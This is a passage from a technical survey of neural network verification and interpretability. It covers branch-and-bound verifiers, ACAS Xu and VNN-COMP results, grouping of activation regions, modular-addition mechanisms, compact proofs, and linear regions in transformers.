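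Repeating these steps gives a form of branch and bound.

```
prove(fixed states):
    bound ← upper bound on the output under the fixed states
    if bound is within the limit: return "holds"
    if one of a few trial inputs breaks the rule: return that input
    if no unit is undecided:
        solve the linear program for this region and return the result
    u ← an undecided unit
    return "holds" if both of these hold, otherwise the violation found:
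        prove(fixed states + u on)
        prove(fixed states + u off)
```

In the square, this examines both regions, so it saves no work. But suppose a larger network has 40 undecided units, which allow up to about a trillion patterns. If fixing three units in every combination makes the bound good enough, eight calculations cover all the patterns. The saving depends on how far inside the limit the worst output lies. If it is only just inside, the verifier may have to split nearly every undecided unit, which amounts to listing the regions.

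Verification is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast on every network. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, which means their proofs are correct but they sometimes reach no verdict. A branch-and-bound proof also covers only one rule, so an auditor who thinks of another has to run the verifier again. The same list of regions could be used to check both rules.

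### ACAS Xu

Researchers have used the networks of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose early prototype proved unsafe, as a benchmark for almost a decade. As Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) explain in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, the system's designers first computed a two-gigabyte table of advice and then compressed it into 45 networks totalling three megabytes. The compression is not exact, so the networks need checking even if the table was right. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft, has six layers of 50 ReLU units, and scores five possible pieces of advice, of which the system follows the one with the lowest score.

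Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules for these networks, called properties 1 to 10, and published them in 2017 with a verifier named Reluplex. Each rule combines a box of inputs with linear conditions on the scores. Under property 3, for example, the network must advise a turn when the two aircraft approach each other head-on. Later tests apply properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, a total of 186 cases. Reluplex took from seconds to days per case and left some unsolved.

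Bak and colleagues used an exact method that splits the input box unit by unit, as in exact enumeration, and checks each finished piece for violations. They store each piece as a star set, a set of points of the form

$$v = c + G\alpha, \qquad \alpha \text{ satisfying a list of linear inequalities.}$$

A layer's weights change only $c$ and $G$, and each split adds one inequality for $\alpha$. Since $\alpha$ has one entry per input, the linear programs have five variables, even though each layer has 50 units. With a limit of ten minutes per case, the basic method solved about 120 of the 180 cases for properties 1 to 4 when it followed one piece to the end before starting the next, and about 90 when it advanced all pieces layer by layer. The difference came mainly from violated properties, because finding one piece that violates the property is enough to settle the case. With further improvements,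 all 180 cases took less than ten minutes each on a laptop.

Even one rule's input box can contain a very large number of pieces. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) reports exact calculations for property 2 that produced 114,155 pieces for one network in about 2.3 hours and 679,523 for another in about 18 hours. The calculation for a third network was unfinished after 48 hours. A rough calculation that kept everything in a single set took about an hour at most for these networks, but could not prove the property. By comparison, Hanin and Rolnick estimate about 20 billion regions over the whole input space for a network with 300 units and five inputs.

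*NNV* (2020) shows the same trade-off on property 3 across all 45 networks. The tool's exact version took 1,371 seconds in total on four cores and decided every case, proving the property for 42 networks and finding violations in three. Its approximate version took 52 seconds in total and proved the property for 29 networks, but left 16 undecided. The exact version was about 20.7 times as fast as Reluplex, which implies that Reluplex took roughly eight hours.

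By 2026 the whole set had become easy to solve. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The rules hold in 139 cases and fail in 47. The winner, α,β-CROWN, found each of the 47 counterexamples in about half a second, not counting start-up time. PyRAT, another of the three, proved most of the true cases in under two seconds, and the slowest took it about 25 seconds.

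| Year | Method | Result on ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Reluplex | seconds to days per case, some unsolved |
| 2020 | *NNV*, exact | property 3 on all 45 networks in 23 minutes |
| 2020 | Bak and colleagues, exact | 180 cases, each under 10 minutes |
| 2026 | three tools at VNN-COMP | 186 cases, each under 2 minutes |

The hardware differs between rows, so not all of the gain comes from better methods. SuperSimple, a simple tool in the 2026 competition, searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds, without splitting anything. It proved 54 of the 139 true cases with bounds alone, so in each of these a single calculation covered every pattern in the rule's input box. The other 85 needed splitting or some other refinement.

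Checking all ten rules does not finish the audit, because the results apply only to those rules. The 2026 competition added 50 cases that test the same family of networks for monotonicity, meaning that an output should move in one direction as an input rises. The networks failed all 50. The ten original rules would not have revealed these failures, which may or may not endanger an aircraft.

### The largest networks

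VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on cloud machines of similar cost, award ten points for each correct answer and deduct 150 for each wrong one. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 cases. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It tightens its linear bounds by gradient steps and adds each split to the calculation as a constraint. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 cases. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

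The table gives the winner's results on some of the larger networks, with ACAS Xu for comparison.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
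| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor measure of how much a verifier has proved about it. VGG16 has about ten thousand times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but the rules for it cover far less. Each rule covers only small changes to a single photograph, affecting anywhere from one pixel to all of them. Because the changes are small, many units are stable and few patterns are possible. The ACAS Xu rules cover whole ranges of flight situations.

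Even on ordinary networks, the best tools can fail to reach an answer when the margin is small. One set of 60 cases uses six image classifiers trained specifically for provable robustness, and includes many cases already known to be difficult. The winning tool solved 38 of the 60. In a larger test of the same classifiers, 2,994 of 60,000 cases were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is built, apart from the function it computes. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that fewer units are stable but every output stays the same. On 120 cases that included such rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, while PyRAT, which had solved all of ACAS Xu, solved 94.

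Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, are harder to verify because their attention layers multiply activations by one another, so the bounds have to enclose curved functions. The two vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Each colour value may change by at most 1/255. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the competition does not require proofs that another program can check. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the cases, had also removed most of those with known counterexamples, which would have exposed false claims. The figure of 123 is safer to rely on, since ACT received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers on other networks.

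The competition includes a set of 1,080 language cases, and two tools solved all of them. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden units decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The proof covers a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence, but a new rewording could fall outside that box. The proof also covers only the classifier, not the language model.

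*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bounds to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The bounds cover attention in the first two layers, not the text the model produces. For the second layer, at a perturbation size of 0.001, the method certified 47.9% of queries by one of its criteria, while CROWN, an older method on which α,β-CROWN builds, certified 0.2%.

An auditor also has to trust the verifier. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict that a rule holds depends on thousands of lines of code being correct. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition, received 94 penalties, and even the winner received one. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Rounding is also a problem. That year the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples whose inputs lay slightly outside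 the permitted range, because accepting them meant a rule could be both proved and refuted.

### How much of the domain is unsafe

A verdict of "violated" can mean that the network fails at one unlikely input or on half the domain. In the square from 1 to 3, the rule that the output must not fall below $-2$ fails exactly where $x$ and $y$ are both greater than 2, which is a quarter of the area.

Branch and bound can find this share by splitting the inputs instead of the units. If we cut the square at $x = 2$, the rule holds throughout the left half, because the output there is never below $-2$. The right half contains both good and bad inputs, so we know only that the unsafe share is between 0 and 50%. If we then cut the right half at $y = 2$, the rule holds in the lower piece and fails in the upper one, except on its edges, so the unsafe share is exactly 25%. On a larger network, an auditor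 can stop early, report the lower and upper limits on the share, and keep the unsafe pieces as a record of where the network fails.

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) study how to count all the inputs that violate a rule. They argue that a yes-or-no answer gives too little information to choose between models, or to build a shield that overrides a network where it is unsafe. The counting problem is #P-complete, so an exact count is intractable in general, as is an exact count of regions. They give an exact method and a randomised one that needs much less computation. The randomised method's bound is correct with a stated probability, so it can occasionally be wrong, unlike the limits from branch and bound.

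The share of the domain's volume where a network fails may differ greatly from the probability of failure in use, because some inputs occur far more often than others. Later methods let the user supply a probability distribution over the inputs. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) tests one such method on an ACAS Xu network. For each of 25 reference situations, it lets two of the five inputs vary by up to 5% of their range and computes bounds on the probability of each of the five pieces of advice. The 125 calculations took 21 seconds each on average, while an earlier tool had needed 33 minutes on better hardware.

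Larger domains are still difficult. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes upper and lower limits on the probability of unsafe advice over the input box for property 2. Branch and bound ran out of time on every network in this comparison. The new method finished by ignoring pieces smaller than $10^{-5}$, and left a smaller gap between its limits than a star-set method that ran for a similar time. The cut-off matters to an auditor looking for a rare hidden fault, because the fault could lie entirely within the unresolved pieces.

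## Grouping patterns into mechanisms

A verifier can cover a trillion activation patterns with a few calculations, but it determines only whether one rule holds. An auditor who wants to know how a network reaches its answers needs a description short enough to read. Gaines and Bi listed five million regions for networks of 64 units, and reading them nonstop at one per second would take almost two months. If the network uses only a few methods across those regions, with small variations, the auditor could read descriptions of the methods instead.

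Most regions in an ordinary network have their own formula, so the auditor has to group regions with similar formulas and then show that one description is accurate enough for every region in the group.

### How similar the regions are

Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, tested how far such grouping can go in four networks trained on the MNIST digits. Fewer than 1% of the images shared a region with another image. For each of a network's ten outputs, they took the formula that applied at each training image, clustered these formulas, and averaged each cluster. They then reclassified 10,000 test images, replacing each image's own formulas with the nearest averages.

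| Network | Original accuracy | 1 cluster per output | 10 clusters | 10,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 128 units | 96.0% | 86.8% | 92.3% | 95.5% |
| Small convolutional network | 98.1% | 67.7% | 86.4% | 97.0% |
| Inception | 99.1% | 9.7% | 96.6% | 97.5% |
| ResNet | 98.9% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 93.8% |

Inception and ResNet are much deeper than the other two. With one formula per output, Inception did no better than guessing, but with ten it recovered to 96.6%.

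This overstates how much ten formulas explain. To classify an image, Sattelberg and colleagues first ran the original network to find the image's own formulas, then looked up the nearest averages. The original network was still needed to select one of ten formulas for each of ten outputs, which allows up to ten billion combinations. Inception's errors also rose from 92 to 340 in 10,000, which matters more to an auditor looking for rare faults than to an engineer.

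Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, found redundancy of this kind in networks that classify small colour photographs. They drew paths from a training image through slightly shifted copies of it, counted the regions along each path, and measured how far the network's output deviated from a straight line between one copy and the next. When they trained increasingly wide versions of one network on data with some wrong labels, the number of regions rose steadily. The deviation peaked at about the width where the network could first fit every label, then fell. The widest networks therefore had the most regions, but the formulas of neighbouring regions differed less than in networks of medium width.

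The number of regions also depends partly on which network computes the function. Plate and colleagues trained networks with five layers of 25 units to reproduce a hilly surface over two inputs, and these had 6,717 regions on average. Networks a fifth smaller, trained to copy them, had 4,321 regions and were almost as accurate. About a third of the larger networks' regions were therefore unnecessary for the task.

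### The polytope lens

An auditor can group regions with similar formulas, but the formulas don't show what a group means. In 2022 Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and nine co-authors proposed that groups of neighbouring regions carry the meanings in a network, a view they call the polytope lens after the mathematical name for flat-sided shapes such as regions. On this view, a feature is a group of nearby regions in which the network transforms inputs in a similar way. Neighbouring regions usually differ in the state of one unit, so the network transforms inputs in both almost alike unless that unit has very large weights.

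A direction keeps its meaning only within a certain range of activation vector lengths. When Alfour and colleagues scaled up all the activations in a layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by the same factor, the network's answer for a picture of a cougar changed to cheetah, because scaling switches units in later layers on or off. This is evidence against the rival view that direction alone carries meaning and length gives only the strength of a feature, since scaling would then leave the meaning unchanged. Alfour and colleagues expected region boundaries to mark the limits of the range.

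In their experiments, they treated the activations of an intermediate layer as the input and studied the regions that later layers divide it into. One such layer in InceptionV1 has 40,768 values, which made listing the regions infeasible, so they sampled activations and grouped nearby ones with a clustering program. Most clusters seemed to have a single meaning, such as one kind of animal in InceptionV1 or strings of DNA letters in the language model GPT2-small. Clustering GPT2-small's on/off patterns, without the sizes of the activations, also gave meaningful groups. One cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained different terms for the patients in a medical trial.

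These clusters do not show that regions describe a network better than directions do. Alfour and colleagues also extracted 64 directions from one layer of GPT2-small, and most of those seemed to have a single meaning too. They judged the meanings by looking at examples and did not count how often each method succeeded.

A more distinctive prediction was that training would place more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The test measured boundary density, which is the number of units that differed between two images' patterns divided by the distance between their activations. Density was higher between classes, and the difference grew in layers closer to the output. The difference was small but far too consistent to be chance, and an untrained network did not show it.

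The prediction about scaling was only half right. Shrinking an activation vector took it across a dense band of boundaries about halfway to zero. Enlarging it often changed the network's answer where boundaries were sparse. The boundaries therefore mark a lower limit on the lengths at which a direction keeps its meaning, but not an upper one.

When the work appeared online, one reader objected that directions alone might be enough to explain a network. Transformers rescale activations to a standard length before each layer uses them. This preserves their direction but could move them into a different region, so training should favour meaningful directions. The researchers agreed that this was plausible, but replied that the two views coincide if every boundary passes through the origin, because each region is then a cone and membership depends only on direction. They added that each layer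 is still non-linear and an explanation has to account for this somewhere. The reader answered that the direction view already does this by treating the non-linear steps as turning meaningful directions in one layer into new ones in the next.

Another reader asked how regions would help combine meanings, such as "sunny day" and "duck". The researchers called this a major open question. Clustering gives every input exactly one label, so if 20 properties can each be present or absent, a list of clusters would need about a million entries to cover every combination, while 20 directions would be enough. Learned dictionaries of features avoid this problem by letting several features be active at once. Alfour and colleagues write that they are unsure whether the benefits of the polytope lens outweigh its drawbacks. Their results suggest that an auditor could sort patterns by meaning, but they don't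 include a complete list of groups or proof that any group has only one meaning.

### Clock and pizza

The reader who defended directions gave the example of a network that does modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour dial, 8 + 7 = 3. The best-known network of this kind adds modulo 113, so it has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. A researcher can check its answer to every one, and then concentrate on how the network computes the answers.

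Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, describe two algorithms that earlier researchers found in such networks. In the clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues described in 2023, the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On the 12-hour dial, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 at 210. The sum is 450 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The network does this by multiplying coordinates, since

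$$\cos(k(a+b)) = \cos(ka)\cos(kb) - \sin(ka)\sin(kb),$$

where $k$ is the angle between one number and the next. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. It repeats this for a handful of values of $k$ and adds the scores, so that a wrong answer which does well on one circle does badly on others.

In the pizza algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues described the same year, the network averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 8 and 7 lies in the direction of 225 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 450 degrees again. The score is now

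$$|\cos(k(a-b)/2)| \, \cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor comes from the distance between the midpoint and the centre. If the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 9 and 3, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction, so the score is zero for every answer. The network then has to rely on circles with other values of $k$.

The scores show which algorithm a network uses, because only the pizza scores depend on the difference between the two numbers. Comparing answers would not show this, since both algorithms can give the right answer for every pair of numbers. Zhong and colleagues found that the algorithm a network learns depends on the design of its attention layer, and that networks with fixed attention can learn the pizza algorithm.

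Neither group explained how the layer of ReLU units computes its part of the algorithm. They ran it on every input and reported that its outputs fitted the algorithm. Yip and colleagues explained the computation for pizza networks that add modulo 59. Nearly all of the 512 units respond mainly to one value of $k$, and each faces a particular direction $\phi$ on the circle for that $k$. A unit is on when the midpoint lies on the side it faces. As the midpoint moves around the circle, units switch on ahead of it and off behind it, so about half are on at any moment.

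Each unit's contribution is like one thin rectangle under a curve, and the units together approximate the area:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

The right-hand side is the clock score, apart from a constant. The 3,481 inputs produce up to 3,481 activation patterns. This one description explains what all of them do and which units are on in each. Yip and colleagues found the same structure in 150 other networks.

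They also found that the pizza networks do not follow the pizza algorithm exactly. For each main value of $k$, a network also uses a weaker circle with twice that value, which helps when the two numbers are nearly opposite. This second circle makes the final scores more like those of the clock algorithm. If an auditor listed the whole mechanism as "pizza", the list would omit the part of the computation that handles the hardest inputs.

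*Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability* interprets small networks that compute logical expressions such as "A and B", using only their weights and without running them. It uses the signs of the weights to find the group of units that computes each expression. The groups overlap, so a single unit seems to respond to unrelated things even though the network's computation is orderly. The paper gives complete interpretations of several small networks, but other interpretations may also fit.

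### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network has only one valid explanation by searching for all valid explanations in networks small enough to allow it. Their main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either is true.

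Researchers often begin by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task on its own. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read every unit as a logical step consistent with the steps before it. They found 536 per circuit on average, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could carry them out. To test each placement, they replaced an internal value with the one from a different input and checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements in total. A full search would have covered 56 algorithms.

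As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm method. No network had exactly one explanation by the circuit method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one by the algorithm method. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search left out the larger circuits. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

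Passing these tests does not show that a list of mechanisms is unique. Two auditors could examine the same network, each produce a list that passes every test, and disagree about what the network does internally. A list of activation patterns does not have this problem, because each input produces exactly one pattern. The ambiguity is most serious for claims of absence. If some unit computes "both inputs are 1" under one valid explanation and no unit does under another, the claim "this network never checks whether both inputs are 1" is neither clearly true nor clearly false.

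Part of the ambiguity arises because the tests are easy to pass. A circuit passes if it can do the task alone, even if the full network relies on other parts, and a network with spare units will contain many such circuits. XOR also has only four inputs. If a unit takes a different value on each, the line between 0 and 1 can go in three places, and each gives a different logical reading. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations per network fell as they added tasks, up to four. A large model uses each unit for far more, which may narrow the choice further, but they note that this would still need to be demonstrated.

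The paper discusses several other replies. One is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in the paper's experiments this did not narrow the candidates to one, and it seems arbitrary to reject an algorithm because it needs one more unit. Another is to use stricter tests, which could require an explanation to account for every internal state and to justify each part it leaves out. A third is to accept several explanations, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and make the same predictions. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network.

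The pragmatic reply is enough for audits whose claims concern only the network's outputs. For those claims, any explanation that leads to a valid proof is sufficient, even if many others would also have worked. The reply does not help with claims about how the network reaches its answers, such as whether it reaches a normal-looking answer in an abnormal way.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of how networks work to prove claims about their outputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer and no ReLU units, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and report the largest. Running all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs shows that the networks are right 99.92% of the time on average. Gross and colleagues asked how much of that accuracy they could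 prove with less computation by using what they knew about the mechanism.

The network attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times more for each step up, and then copies whatever it attends to. The paper presents 102 proof procedures that use this knowledge to different degrees. Each procedure assumes that the parts the explanation leaves out take whatever values would do the most harm, so a poor explanation weakens the guarantee but cannot make it false.

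| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the input 12, 60, 31, 5, it checks simpler inputs that also contain 60, end in 5 and include at most one other number from the original, such as 12, 60, 12, 5 and 31, 60, 31, 5. If the network answers 60 for all of these, it must also answer 60 for the original input, which is a mixture of them. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number range instead of the fourth power. Together with reusing intermediate results, this means the proof needs about four million times less computation than running every input. The advantage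 grows with input length. According to the formulas for computation, adding a fifth number would multiply the work by 80 for the exhaustive check but only by about 1.6 for the cubic proof.

A sub-cubic proof must use more of the mechanism. The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table whose rows are nearly identical, because each score depends almost entirely on the number being attended to. The proof replaces the table with one repeated row and allows for the largest error this could cause. It also treats all numbers well below the maximum as one group and assumes the worst case among them.

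The refinement in the table's last two rows accounts for dependence between terms. Suppose one term is 10 when the other is 0, and 0 when the other is 10. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues move the predictable part of one term into the other before taking minimums, which doubles the accuracy they can prove with about the same amount of computation. The bounds also tend to be tighter in networks whose attention table is closer to a single repeated row, and so matches the explanation better.

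The cubic proof of 95.3% accuracy leaves the network's behavior unproven on about 790,000 inputs, far too many to support a claim that the network never does something. But the proof identifies the inputs it certifies, so an auditor could run the rest one by one, with about a twentieth of the computation needed to run every input. The sub-cubic proof would leave about 5 million inputs to run.

Later work applied the method to other networks. Yip and colleagues used their account of the ReLU layer in modular addition to bound its error without running every pair of numbers. Computing the bound takes time proportional to the number of weights. They count it as meaningful whenever the possible error is smaller than the quantity being approximated, which is a low bar. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks (2024)* covers a broader family of tasks, such as combining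 two rotations of a solid into one. Earlier researchers had explained networks trained on these tasks in conflicting ways. The paper turned those explanations into proofs, and its own explanation gave tighter bounds with less computation.

Researchers can therefore use proofs to rank explanations, which partly addresses the problem of non-uniqueness. *Evaluating Explanations (2025)* treats compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's internal causes, however researchers found it. The ranking may not identify a single best explanation, since one may give a shorter proof and another a tighter bound. Proof length is also less informative on tiny tasks. For XOR, running all four inputs is already a very short proof, so proof length would do little to separate the 45,500 explanations that Méloux and colleagues found.

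The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks is that small errors accumulate. The attention table in these networks is a product of several matrices, each close to a simple one. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to allow for the worst way the leftover errors could combine. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. In the real network the errors mostly don't reinforce each other, but they could only show this by multiplying out the full matrices, which is the work a short proof is meant to avoid. This happened within one layer, and the errors can grow further with each added layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. They suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, which would scale better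 but would no longer be a proof.

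## Regions in transformers and language models

Gross and colleagues proved how accurate their small transformers are without listing any activation patterns. Full-size language models have no regions in which they compute a single affine function, so an auditor who wanted such a list for one of them would first have to decide what it should contain.

### Why the exact regions disappear

A transformer turns each token of a text into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which is an ordinary network with one hidden layer that processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received.

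In the attention part, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a token with query $q$, it compares $q$ with the keys $k_j$ of the $N$ tokens in view and averages their values $v_j$:

$$A(q) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j v_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j/\tau}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} e^{q \cdot k_l/\tau}}.$$

The dot product $q \cdot k_j$ is the token's score, and the formula for the weights $p_j$ is the softmax function. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ is a fixed constant, and the lower it is, the more weight goes to the token with the highest score. A layer usually runs several copies of this procedure, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

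With $\tau = 1$ and two tokens that score 2 and 1.9, the weights are about 0.52 and 0.48. Any change in the query shifts these weights slightly, so the output follows a curve. The output is generally not affine on the set of inputs the auditor picks, however small that set is.

The feed-forward part has the same problem. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that most current language models have replaced ReLU with smooth functions such as SiLU and GELU. SiLU is $z/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives 0.73 at $z = 1$ and −0.27 at $z = -1$, where ReLU gives 1 and 0. A unit that ReLU would turn off therefore still affects the result. These models also multiply each unit's output by a second weighted sum of the inputs, which is called gating. Even with ReLU in place of SiLU, the product would be quadratic wherever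 the unit was on.

*Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2023) keeps the idea of a pattern by treating a smooth unit as a ReLU whose state is uncertain. A SiLU unit that receives $z$ is then on with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and its output is the average over the two states. Assigning each unit its more likely state, which is on when $z$ is positive and off when $z$ is negative, gives every input a definite pattern. However, the affine formula for that pattern only approximates what the model computes, so a linear program that finds no violation in the region does not prove that the real model has none there.

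### Attention that picks a single token

The transformer has exact regions again in the limit of zero temperature, where the highest-scoring token gets all the weight and the head copies that token's value. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (Su and Liu, 2026) counts the regions of this simplified transformer.

If the keys are fixed and only the query varies, token $j$ scores highest wherever $q \cdot k_j \ge q \cdot k_l$ for every other token $l$. These inequalities are linear in $q$, so the region of query space where each token scores highest is convex. For example, four tokens with the keys $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$, $(-1, -1)$ and $(0, 0)$ have the scores $2q_1$, $2q_2$, $-q_1 - q_2$ and $0$. The first three tokens score highest on three wedges that meet at the origin. The fourth never has the strictly highest score, because $q_1$ and $q_2$ would both have to be negative and their sum positive.

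One head thus divides the space into at most $N$ pieces, and $H$ heads together allow at most $N^H$ combinations of winners. If there are at least as many heads as dimensions in a token's vector, the geometry sets a lower limit, of the order of $(HN)^{d-1}$ for vectors with $d$ dimensions. The exponent is $d-1$ because doubling a query doubles all its scores and leaves the winner unchanged, so only its direction matters. The feed-forward part cuts each piece further, by a factor that does not depend on $N$. The next layer then divides every existing piece in the same way, so over $L$ layers the maximum number of regions grows as

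$$N^{\min(H,\,d-1)\,L}.$$

Su and Liu prove that no choice of weights exceeds this rate and that some choice reaches it. They prove the second claim using folding, a technique Montúfar and colleagues used for ReLU networks.

For 1,000 tokens and a model with 8 heads, 2 layers and vectors of more than 8 dimensions, the exponent is 16 and the formula gives $1000^{16} = 10^{48}$. The formula leaves out a constant factor that depends on everything except $N$, so this figure is an order of growth and not a count. Doubling the length of the text multiplies it by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. For a model with 20 heads and 24 layers, which is still small for a language model, the formula gives $10^{1440}$ at 1,000 tokens.

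The result assumes that one token's vector varies while the keys and values of all other tokens stay fixed in every layer, and that the feed-forward units are ReLUs. It also assumes that the model has no normalisation steps, which in real transformers divide each vector by a measure of its size and so add another nonlinearity. A technical condition rules out weights that make a boundary vanish inside a region. Su and Liu count open connected regions, the fourth of the six definitions that Stargalla and colleagues distinguish, so a list of activation patterns could have more entries than their count.

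The assumption that the other tokens are fixed matters most for an audit. If the whole text can vary, the keys change along with the queries, and Su and Liu note that the inequalities become quadratic. The boundaries are then curved, so linear programming no longer applies. If only the last token varies, an auditor doesn't need to list regions and can instead run the model on each of the 50,000 or so tokens in its vocabulary. Nearly all of the $10^{48}$ regions would contain no actual token.

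Two other papers find regions in transformers by restricting the model. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) proves that the number of regions such a model can have grows exponentially with depth. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) considers a transformer with a single input, for which the attention part is affine. If the feed-forward units are piecewise linear, the model divides its input space into affine regions much as a ReLU network does.

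### How much carries over to real attention

Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so for given queries and keys the same token gets the most weight at every temperature. An auditor can therefore record which token got the most weight in each head of a real model. This record is exactly defined and needs no threshold.

The output is another matter. Su and Liu prove that if the winner's score leads every other score by at least $\delta$, the real output differs from the winner's value by at most

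$$D\,(N-1)\,e^{-\delta/\tau},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between the winner's value and any other token's value. Because the output is an average of the values, it can never be further than $D$ from the winner's value anyway. With 1,000 tokens and $\tau = 1$, the bound says something new only if the lead exceeds $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$, which means that the winner has about 1,000 times the weight of the runner-up. To bring the bound down to 1% of $D$, the lead must be about 11.5. For a head that spreads its weight over many tokens, the simplified model is a poor description.

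The theorem also covers only one head with given inputs. In a deep model, the simplified first layer outputs different vectors from the real one, so later layers compute different queries and keys and may have different winners. Su and Liu state that their region counts apply to the simplified model and that real attention is not piecewise affine. The record of winners is therefore a usable label for what a real model does, but it does not provide the formula that made regions checkable.

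### On and off in trained language models

A few large models still have units with an exact off state because they use squared ReLU, which gives zero for a negative total $z$ and $z^2$ for a positive one. Their activation patterns are therefore well defined, even though the function within each pattern is not affine. *BitSparse* (2026) measures how many of these units are off. In Nemotron-H-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, the share averaged 92.7% and was at least 91.7% in each of 256 batches of text. In a transformer with 162 million parameters, the share was about 50% at the start of training and soon rose to 82%.

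When few units are on, each pattern is quicker to write down, but there are still too many possible patterns to list. In a layer of 10,000 units, there are about $10^{1130}$ ways to choose which 727 are on, compared with $10^{3010}$ patterns if any number can be on.

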